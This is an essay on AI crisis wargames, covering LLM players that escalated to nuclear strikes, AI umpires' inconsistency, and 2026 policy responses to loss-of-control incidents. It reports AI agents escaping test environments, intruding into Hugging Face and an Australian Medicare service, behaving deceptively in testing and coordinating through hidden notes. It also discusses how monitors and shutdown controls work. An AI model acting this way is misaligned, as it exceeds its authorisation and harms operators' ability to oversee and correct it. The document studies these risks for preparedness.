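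Payne's games suggest that a known last turn can strongly affect how players act. Nine games had no explicit deadline and 12 had one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. These percentages come from small samples. The figures for nuclear use are consistent with one of six appearances without a deadline and eight of eight with one, if both sides count when the model played itself. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

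The same games show that offering players an option doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Players could choose from 30 actions, including eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. In about 650 choices, no model made a concession. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring may also have contributed, because every game ended with a winner and a loser. A version in which both sides could do well would help separate these explanations.

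Presenting a decision as a game can change the answer players give. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 study of military decisions by language models, cites a hypothesis by Emery that players escalate more in very abstract, computer-assisted games because these games hide the moral consequences of conflict. An experiment in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) illustrates this hypothesis but does not test it. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. In that game, a launch eliminated the opponent, who had no nuclear weapons, and ended play, so the player never saw the aftermath.

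The language of the prompt also affected players' decisions. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, even though the strategic situation was the same. Designers who use AI players therefore need to check for effects of wording that they might never think to look for in a game with people.

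### Comparisons with human players

The most direct comparison between people and models dates from 2024, when Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national security experts, who played in teams, and to language models that simulated such teams. Payne recounts that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because companies have since released much more capable models and the size of the gap may have changed. The method is still good because the experts and the models faced the same crisis.

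Good comparisons between groups of people are harder to arrange. None of the AI exercises described so far has run the same scenario with both officials and students enough times to compare the two groups.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that 30% of groups of officials would confront China in a given scenario, compared with 60% of groups of students. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 40 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 13 players in each group, that is more than 1,000 people for one comparison in one scenario. RAND had assembled fewer than those 80 or so groups for its whole series by October 2025.

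In a group exercise, the number of groups matters more than the number of players, because thirteen people who talk for two hours and then give the president one recommendation have made only one decision. A confident first speaker can influence everyone else, and a facilitator who wants a clear recommendation may play down a disagreement. To see how much the group changed its members' minds, the facilitator could ask each player for a private recommendation before and after the discussion. This would take a few minutes and preserve minority views that the final recommendation leaves out.

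League and Dawson think a full set of experiments on players, umpires and rules would be too large even for a well-funded programme with human players. They also say that most of the wargames they have reviewed that were presented as analytic, meaning designed like scientific experiments, lack adequate controls and measures of statistical significance. This is a fair criticism of exercises whose designers claim to have tested something, but it applies less to sessions that RAND or a government holds mainly to prepare participants.

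### What happens when the umpire changes

Wargamers have disagreed about umpires since the 19th century. In the 1820s, players of the Prussian Kriegsspiel settled battles with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement instead, because the rules were too slow. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reports that the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin calls the umpire the dominant player, because the umpire decides what each move achieves and so controls the reality that everyone else sees. Downes-Martin wants analysts to study the umpire's behaviour as they study the players'.

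Epstein compared AI umpires using nine games about the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, keeping the actions and dice rolls the same and changing only the umpire. The roles included the AI company, the investigators, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents. Scripted players took 378 actions. For each action, the player stated the chance of success and listed arguments for and against, and an umpire turned these into a target for a 20-sided die.

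For example, a player claims a 60% chance of success and rolls a 10. The rulebook sets the target at 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action, sets the target at 12 and adds nothing, so the action fails.

Epstein then asked the same models to rule on the same actions again. The table gives the share of results that changed.

| Who sets the target | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
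| --- | --- | --- |
| The rulebook alone | None | None |
| The rulebook, with adjustments by the model | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| The model alone | 15.9% | 13.5% |

Epstein acknowledges that an umpire who starts from a rule was likely to be more consistent, but the size of the difference is still useful. When the umpire judged freely, switching between the two models changed only about three percentage points more results than asking the same model twice. On this evidence, a designer should decide how much freedom to give an AI umpire before choosing a model.

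A designer who checks only the overall success rate, to see whether the umpire is generous or strict, can miss these changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the reversals cancelled out.

Whether the reversals affect an exercise's conclusions depends largely on how many rulings each conclusion needs. In the original exercise, the next generation of agents resumed its predecessors' work in six of the nine games, a finding that depended on just 15 rulings across all nine. With the panel as umpire, the agents resumed the work in all nine games, and the count changed every time Epstein re-ran a single model. The finding that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every umpire, and the number fell to eight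 in only one re-run.

Designers of other AI exercises could make the same count. The ending of Intelligence Rising may depend on a single judgement about how safe an AI system is, while its pattern of espionage comes from many moves by many teams. Any one ruling should therefore affect the facilitators' reports of frequent spying much less than their reports of how the games ended. But a count doesn't correct for an umpire's consistent bias. A facilitator who thinks cyberattacks usually work, for example, will encourage spying in every game.

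The rules of an exercise can also bias its results. Epstein's players gave their actions an average success rate of 58.5%, but the rules raised it to about 74%. They added up to three points to the roll when a player listed more arguments for an action than against it, and each point was normally worth five percentage points. Whoever wrote that rule built in an optimistic view of how often plans succeed, and the umpire applied it consistently.

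Epstein's study has no correct answers to compare the rulings with, so it measures only consistency. The Long Game Project, where Epstein works, also produced the original exercise. No human umpire ruled on the 378 actions, so the study can't show whether one would be more consistent than a model. A person who ruled on the same actions twice, six weeks apart, might well change more than 16% of the rulings.

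### The case for AI players and umpires

The strongest argument for AI players is that they make large experiments practical. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that planners can run many more simulations with models than with people. The comparison between officials and students would need 80 sessions and more than 1,000 people. A model needs far less time and starts each run with no memory of the last one unless somebody supplies a record.

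AI players can also take roles that are hard to fill. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO exercise in the Arctic that tested whether an AI could play a realistic Russia. NSI tried this because human experts who play the enemy are expensive, often unavailable, and biased in their own ways. Exercises about AI crises have a similar problem, since few organisers can invite a Chinese official to play Beijing. But using a model may not solve this, because models seem to have national stereotypes of their own. *Managing Escalation* describes tests in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

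Some seminars at the US Army War College used language models as umpires to speed up rulings in the 2026 academic year, after games with strict rules had produced mixed results, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal. The instructor could overrule any ruling that seemed absurd. This approach could also help facilitators of AI exercises, who often have to rule quickly on unfamiliar plans.

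Some evidence also suggests that models are better at showing the effect of a rule than at predicting how often something will happen. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini in games about the risk of war. Some models were much more warlike than others, but changing the structure of the game had the same main effects in each model. If that result holds more widely, designers could use models to find the rules that matter most, then test those rules in their limited time with human players.

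Finally, League and Dawson argue that wargames should include AI systems because some future crises will involve AI advisers, and an exercise without them would be unrealistic. In the AI Futures Project's game, a person plays the AI, but a real model could sometimes take the role. Its moves would be direct evidence of how that model behaves under the instructions it was given.

### The case against

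When a language model plays a president, its choices are evidence about the model, and current research casts doubt on whether a real president would act the same way. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared models with people in repeated games about cooperation and found that the models matched people better as a group than as individuals. This is a serious weakness for crisis exercises, because their designers mainly want to know why particular people made particular choices. A simulated cabinet might reach a believable decision for reasons that no real minister would have.

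Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that AI models will ever replace people in open-ended games. Cohen thinks human players' grudges, favourites and bad memories make a game more like a real conflict. Models have too many facts available, more than even a very well-informed official could recall. Cohen also worries that a model might break the rules to finish a task, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident, or reveal what players had said in confidence.

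A designer could partly answer some of these objections by giving a model a grudge or limiting what it knows, and Hogan and Brennen's hawks show that instructions can change how a model plays. But human players bring their own grudges and forget things unprompted, while the designer would have to decide which grudges a model holds and what it forgets, and those choices would become part of the design.

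The case against AI umpires is partly about accountability. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, observes that when models both play and adjudicate, their language determines what an actor attempts and also what happens in the simulated world. The paper names five ways in which such games can fail:

- decision laundering
- adjudication opacity
- role collapse
- escalation-through-adjudication
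- failure of strategic imagination

Matlin argues that nobody should use a wargame with language models to inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. Good results on ordinary benchmarks wouldn't be enough. In Matlin's view, the proper use of open-ended games today is to stress-test AI systems that might influence real decisions.

League and Dawson also want AI systems in wargames so that people can see how those systems perform in a crisis. They disagree with Matlin mainly about what else the games can be used for. League and Dawson hope that better calibration will eventually make AI players useful for studying strategy, while Matlin would require a much higher standard of proof before anyone acted on the results. Matlin was more optimistic about the models' abilities than about their safety. A year earlier, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues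 had argued in *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025) that AI was rapidly approaching human experts' skill at strategic planning.

Epstein's results support some of the worry about AI umpires. The four models on the panel made 1,511 rulings and could have answered "not sure" on any of them, but never did. The amount of disagreement within the panel also did not help predict which results would differ from the rulebook's. Neither uncertainty nor disagreement would therefore have helped a facilitator choose which rulings to review.

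Human umpires wouldn't meet Matlin's standard either. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising sometimes ruled differently on the same kind of event, and nobody has an auditable safety case for them. But players can argue with a facilitator and ask for reasons, and a weak answer may be obvious to everyone in the room, whereas a model can produce a fluent justification for either ruling. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), a wargame designer's account, suggests a reasonable division of work. A model can play the enemy and draft rulings, but a person should make the final call and separate real insights from artefacts.

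### What repeated runs can show

More runs help with some problems but not with others. Suppose that something happens in a fraction *p* of all possible runs. The chance of never seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, we would probably have seen it at least once. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with never seeing it, called the 95% upper bound, is therefore

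*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times. If none of the four groups mentioned an idea, the upper bound on the share of similar groups that would think of it is 53%. The bound falls to 26% with ten runs and 7% with 43.

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to strike back at the rogue agents, but four groups are too few to show that most similar groups would. If something happens in every one of *n* independent runs, the 95% lower bound on its rate is 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 47% for four runs.

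These bounds assume that the runs are independent, but runs that share a facilitator are not independent. Three facilitators ran the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, about 14 each if they split them equally, and no team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns. If one facilitator described the option to delay in a discouraging way, that would have affected all of that facilitator's games.

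Statisticians adjust for the similarity between games with the same facilitator by calculating an effective number of games, *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of games, *m* is the number per facilitator, and *ρ* measures the similarity. Nobody has measured *ρ* for Intelligence Rising. The table shows how much *ρ* matters if each game counts as one opportunity to delay.

| Assumed correlation between a facilitator's games | Effective number of games | Upper bound on the rate of delay |
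| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 26 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 41% |

If the correlation between games is 0.2, which is plausible when a game relies so heavily on the facilitator's judgement, the 43 games provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. The equivalent number is probably lower, because some of the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe ended before any team could deploy. If only 25 games reached that point, the bound would be 11% for independent games and about 26% with a correlation of 0.2.

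Epstein's study contains 378 rulings, but rulings in the same game share a story and a record of earlier decisions, so Epstein based the main margins of error on the nine games. Treating each ruling as independent would have given narrower margins, and several differences that might then have looked convincing became uncertain. A report on a human exercise could likewise base its margins on the number of groups or facilitators instead of individual players.

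Running a game more times does not remove a bias that affects every run. Suppose that 20% of real companies would delay a dangerous deployment, but that the game's last turn reduces this to 2% among players. After 1,000 games, the designers would have a precise estimate of about 2%, which would be 18 percentage points too low.

Organizers would learn far more by varying whether players know which turn is last than by repeating the same game, which cannot show whether that knowledge affects players' choices. They could run 20 games with a known last turn and 20 with a hidden one, and divide each set evenly among the facilitators. Suppose no team delayed in the first set and teams delayed in six games of the second. If knowing the last turn made no difference and the games were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

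### Are games supposed to estimate probabilities?

Many wargame designers would say that this criticism misses the purpose of their work. Cohen says that professional designers usually study how a game unfolds more than how it ends. On this view, a game is a way to find questions, and one group is enough to find a good one. If a player asks who can authorise the shutdown of a data centre and nobody knows, the government needs to find out, even if no other group would have asked.

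This is a good defence of claims that stay within its limits. Smith and colleagues list what the Robot Insurgency players found missing, and officials can check each item without knowing how many groups raised it. The modest aims of the 1993 nuclear exercises and the AI Futures Project's game don't depend on representative results either.

The defence doesn't cover claims about how governments, AI systems or people in general behave. Examples are the Intelligence Rising facilitators' view of Beijing, the use of the AI Futures Project's games to defend AI 2027, and Girven's claim about how decisions change when technology speeds up. For such claims, the number of runs, the choice of players and the effect of the rules all matter.

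No team delayed deployment, so it is important to ask what would persuade a company to wait, but this result is weak evidence of what real companies would do.

Design also affects which questions players think about. In Robot Insurgency, for example, the agents were silent, so no group had to consider whether to bargain with them. Designers could look for questions a scenario leaves out by asking a few groups to rewrite it before they play it.

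## The gaps that recur and what has been done about them

The table compares seven exercises on six gaps. It separates gaps that players raised on their own ("volunteered") from those introduced by the scenario, the rules or the organisers' questions ("prompted"), because a gap that players find for themselves is better evidence. "Absent" means that published accounts don't mention the gap, though someone in the exercise may have raised it.

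| Gap | Intelligence Rising | Robot Insurgency | Two Moonshots | Viral Uplift | RAND's European exercises | AI Futures Project's game | Ottawa workshop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying who or what caused an incident | Prompted | Prompted | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Authority and means to shut systems down | Absent | Prompted | Absent | Absent | Absent | Volunteered | Volunteered |
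| Government access to AI expertise | Absent | Volunteered | Prompted | Absent | Volunteered | Absent | Volunteered |
| Contact between rival states | Prompted | Volunteered | Prompted | Absent | Prompted | Volunteered | Volunteered |
| Communications that survive an attack | Absent | Volunteered | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Acting before a crisis | Prompted | Prompted | Prompted | Prompted | Volunteered | Absent | Prompted |

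Some of these marks are debatable. Officials in Europe and players in Viral Uplift discussed restricting access to AI models. The table doesn't count this as a shutdown, because keeping new users out doesn't stop a system that is already running. Predd and colleagues and Shenk and colleagues both set out to learn how the United States should prepare, so their exercises prompted players to consider acting early, whatever they then proposed.

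Contact between rival states has the broadest support. Players raised it on their own in formats as different as a scripted committee meeting, an open-ended game and a day of discussion. This is stronger evidence than the agreement of all four Robot Insurgency groups on working with other countries, because those groups faced nearly the same script. Shutdowns also have fairly good support. The AI Futures Project's players in Washington could have tried almost anything and chose to unplug every server.

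Attribution is a real problem, but the exercises are poor evidence of how common it would be. Although it is prominent in Robot Insurgency, it appears only in the two exercises whose designers concealed who had done what. Only one Robot Insurgency group raised the need for communications that survive an attack. The Ottawa participants raised a related need, for records and systems that work without computers.

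The exercises aren't fully independent, since RAND designed four of the seven and people who already worried about AI played in several of them.

### Finding the cause

In October 2026 the US government's standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the guidance also covers agents that are far from superhuman.

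The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If a hacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies don't treat the result as primarily a control incident. They define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

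Under these definitions, investigators have to determine the cause before they can classify the event. Suppose an agent copies a customer database to an outside server. If somebody planted the instruction, the company needs to look for an intruder. Otherwise, it needs to check whether its other agents are doing the same thing. The Robot Insurgency players had a similar difficulty even after they learned that AI was responsible.

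The definitions also separate control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. People easily confuse the two. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both, but one that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery might cause only a control incident.

This is a broader view than the government had taken before. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides from May, shares a working definition with CISA's playbook that treats AI as the victim or target. Slides from a NIST workshop list attacks on AI and harm from AI misuse or malfunction as separate lines of work.

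### Shutting systems down

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Robot Insurgency's players had doubted that the government had enough means or authority, and the bill would supply both.

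The bill's trigger for a shutdown order is a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarises as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The October guidance uses a different test, based on what the operator instructed, and the two can give different answers. If a customer orders an agent to break into a competitor's network, the break-in might meet the bill's definition because the developer didn't intend it, but it wouldn't be a control incident under the guidance because the operator instructed it. A company could therefore receive a shutdown order for an event that its own incident plan treats as ordinary misuse.

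A shutdown order also works only on systems that the company still controls. It would be most useful in the first hours, while a rogue agent depends on its developer's servers, and much less useful once copies are running elsewhere, as in the second turn of Robot Insurgency. Power over AI models also wouldn't settle which water plants, vehicles or factories to disconnect, the question that the players found hardest.

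The October guidance recommends that companies write a control policy that sets out intended responses to defined scenarios, and use software to enforce those responses automatically. The three agencies also want mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the agencies want senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being briefed on the risks.

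Involving an executive could easily slow the response in the middle of the night. A company could avoid this delay by letting software stop an agent immediately and requiring an executive to approve the restart.

An automatic stop also depends on a monitor that notices the problem. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies rightly caution against relying on AI alone, since a monitor with the same weaknesses as the agent may overlook the agent's mistakes. But a company that follows this advice has to decide which small share of the record its staff will read.

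### Expertise inside government

Governments have more AI expertise than many players assumed. NIST and the NSA each have a centre for advanced AI, and both centres helped write the October guidance. In Britain, the AI Security Institute is evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

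The Robot Insurgency players wanted a team that could take a captured copy of a hostile agent and find a weakness within days or hours. This is different from testing a model before release, when an evaluator usually has the developer's help and knows which model is on the machine. An emergency team might have neither. The centres could probably form the core of such a team, but they would need staff on call, legal access to company records and practice with unfamiliar agents.

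A forum at the US Capitol in September 2025 reached similar conclusions without using a crisis scenario. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that about 80 people from government, industry, research and civil society took part. Panelists thought the US government lacked the capacity to respond effectively to more autonomous AI. The federation's options for closing this gap include independent government testing, trusted ways to exchange information with AI developers, and a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from many agencies.

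The forum is useful support because its participants were not given a script with a dishonest company or a rogue agent. It isn't fully independent evidence, since RAND experts took part. A hub could stop five agencies from asking a company the same question, but that would solve only part of the problem, because someone would still have to understand the answer.

The October guidance also encourages companies to work with independent auditors. According to Johnson, critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. Those firms know how to preserve evidence and remove an intruder from a network but, unlike the research organisations, may never have studied why a model conceals what it is doing. A company would do well to have both under contract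 before it needs them.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Players in Robot Insurgency wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before any crisis. The US and Chinese governments agreed to create something similar in September 2026, when President Trump hosted President Xi in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and China's State Council confirming one for "AI incidents". The two governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

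*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that the agreement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In November, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the dialogue in Shenzhen would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert.

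The channel's usefulness depends on the threshold for reporting an incident. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of AI agents may have escaped from test environments over the summer. A thousand escapes in three months would be about 11 a day. If Washington reported all of them, Beijing would soon stop reading the messages. If it reported only fatal attacks, the channel would go unused until the two governments were already suspicious of each other. They might instead report any agent that reaches a computer in the other country, although tracing an agent can take time.

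European officials had the same problem at home, where they spent much of their exercise debating whether the attacks were a national crisis. The October guidance advises companies to set criteria and severity scores for incidents, but lists severity scoring as an area for future work. Until there is an agreed scale, it will be hard for a company to tell its government how serious an incident is, or for that government to tell Chinese officials.

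Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. The same danger arose in Robot Insurgency, where players who suspected China of the attack wanted to treat it as an act of war. A message on the channel would help only if the recipient believed it, and a government that had launched an attack would have strong reason to blame a rogue AI.

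After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement might prevent an AI system from starting a war by itself, but it wouldn't prevent two presidents from starting one because they had blamed each other for a rogue AI's attack. In the same interview, Bessent described "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, so China would be an early suspect in a real incident.

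The channel also connects only the US and China, and other countries will probably need some way to receive warnings too. OpenAI disclosed that during internal training and evaluation in June, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. A US–China channel would be no use to Australia in such a case.

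### Communications that survive an attack

No public measure from 2026 seems aimed mainly at this gap. The October guidance recommends channels for outsiders to report an incident to the company, and its ten headings include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. All of this becomes difficult if the agent has compromised email and phones.

The guidance covers communication between agents in much more detail. The three agencies advise companies to restrict unauthorised channels, limit agents' access to networks, and use each set of test computers only once where possible. Johnson says testers should also look for places where agents could leave each other notes and coordinate in secret. These measures make it less likely that an agent will reach the systems people use to respond, but they don't provide a substitute for those systems if it does.

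A company and its regulator could set up a modest, inexpensive substitute by keeping printed contact lists, agreeing on phrases that prove who is calling, and holding one drill a year without their normal email and phones. This gap may have received little attention partly because few players raised it and because in most exercises everyone who needs to talk is already in the same room.

### Acting before a crisis

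Researchers had proposed plans for responding to a loss of control over AI before the incidents of summer 2026. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, recommended stronger safety cultures and systems with security designed in from the start. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), published that November by Apollo Research, which studies AI deception, analysed different degrees of loss of control and offered tools that policymakers could use immediately. Distinguishing degrees is especially useful because a government can plan a different response to each one, and the US–China channel still has no graded responses of this kind.

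Some official advice also came early. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the NSA and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on adopting AI agents carefully.

The UK government announced its own measures on 12 October. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which the Cabinet Office thinks could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Ministers will also consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services, including against loss of control. The most concrete result so far is that two pilots using AI have helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, while much of the rest is a commitment to study the problems.

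Reporting near-misses may be the most promising idea in the British plan. Ottawa participants wanted incident reports like those in aviation, where a pilot's account of a near-miss can help other pilots avoid a crash. As with problems found in drills, a high number of reports may only mean that a company looks carefully, and punishing it would discourage it from looking. The government says it will work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to report.

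American agencies wrote their guidance mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents, and it has less on how the people those agents might harm should prepare. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is a little harsh, since the guidance includes reporting channels for affected third parties, but a hospital with a rogue agent in its network still needs instructions of its own. On the day Parnes's article appeared, Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported new CISA guidance on defensive measures, as government agencies and critical infrastructure face more AI-driven attacks.

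### Whether the exercises deserve credit

Officials and journalists mostly attribute these measures to causes other than the exercises, even though several resemble what players had asked for.

| Measure | Date | Reason or background reported | Exercise credited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CISA's playbook on attacks against AI | January 2025 | Feedback from two exercises in 2024 | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | An OpenAI agent's intrusion at Hugging Face | None |
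| US–China incident channel | September 2026 | Talks before the Trump–Xi summit | None |
| UK measures | October 2026 | Increasingly powerful and autonomous AI | None |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | October 2026 | A summer of escapes from test environments | None |

The evidence shows only that the four measures of 2026 came after the exercises, not that the exercises led to them. Rozen reports that Lieu introduced his bill days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and quotes him on the need to deal with a model that has "gone rogue". Lieu had also taken part in the Capitol forum ten months earlier, in September 2025, where RAND experts were present and participants discussed loss of control, but the forum wasn't an exercise.

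The exercises may have had an effect that nobody recorded. An official who had spent two hours imagining a rogue agent might have understood the news from Hugging Face faster than a colleague who hadn't. To find out, researchers could ask the people who drafted these measures whether they had taken part in an exercise and what they learned from it. The three agencies' guidance recommends drills and simulations, but drills have long been standard in cybersecurity, so this isn't a sign that the AI exercises persuaded them.

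### What a real incident adds

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported an "unsanctioned incident" during cyber testing. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026), models from Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond what the testers intended and showed "novel and potentially deceptive" behaviour.

The exercises had anticipated the general idea. RAND imagined agents acting on their own through computer networks, and players of the AI Futures Project's game regularly had to decide whether an AI was deceiving them. That game was perhaps the better preparation, because its players had both trusted deceptive AIs and distrusted honest ones. The word "potentially" in the institute's account suggests similar uncertainty about what the models were doing.

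None of the seven exercises had this setting. Players usually imagined a government that was short of experts and dependent on a company for information. Here a government body with its own experts was running the test, so it knew which models were involved and who had made them. Attribution and access to expertise were much smaller problems than in Robot Insurgency, but the behaviour was still hard to interpret. The institute had also helped to develop RAND's European exercises, in which criminals misuse a model. In its own incident, the models themselves went beyond what anyone had authorised.

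Most exercises also involve a single rogue system or careless developer. The institute's incident involved models from two companies, and Johnson reports that Google, Meta and others disclosed escapes from test environments over the same summer. Cybersecurity experts said those environments lacked technical controls and outside monitoring. If companies share such weaknesses, a government can't assume it will be safe to switch to a competitor's model after an incident. The final safety roll in Intelligence Rising leaves out this kind of shared failure.

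The largest omission may be the volume of incidents. Players receive one crisis and know that it matters, while real officials could receive hundreds of reports and have to find the few that matter. Suppose that five of 1,000 incidents are serious, and that a review team flags 90% of the serious ones and 5% of the others. The team would flag about 54 incidents, only four or five of them serious, and would have about a 40% chance of missing at least one serious incident. A designer could let players practice this by giving them 50 short reports at the start of a session, one of which describes the beginning of a disaster, and seeing whether they identify it before the facilitator points it out.
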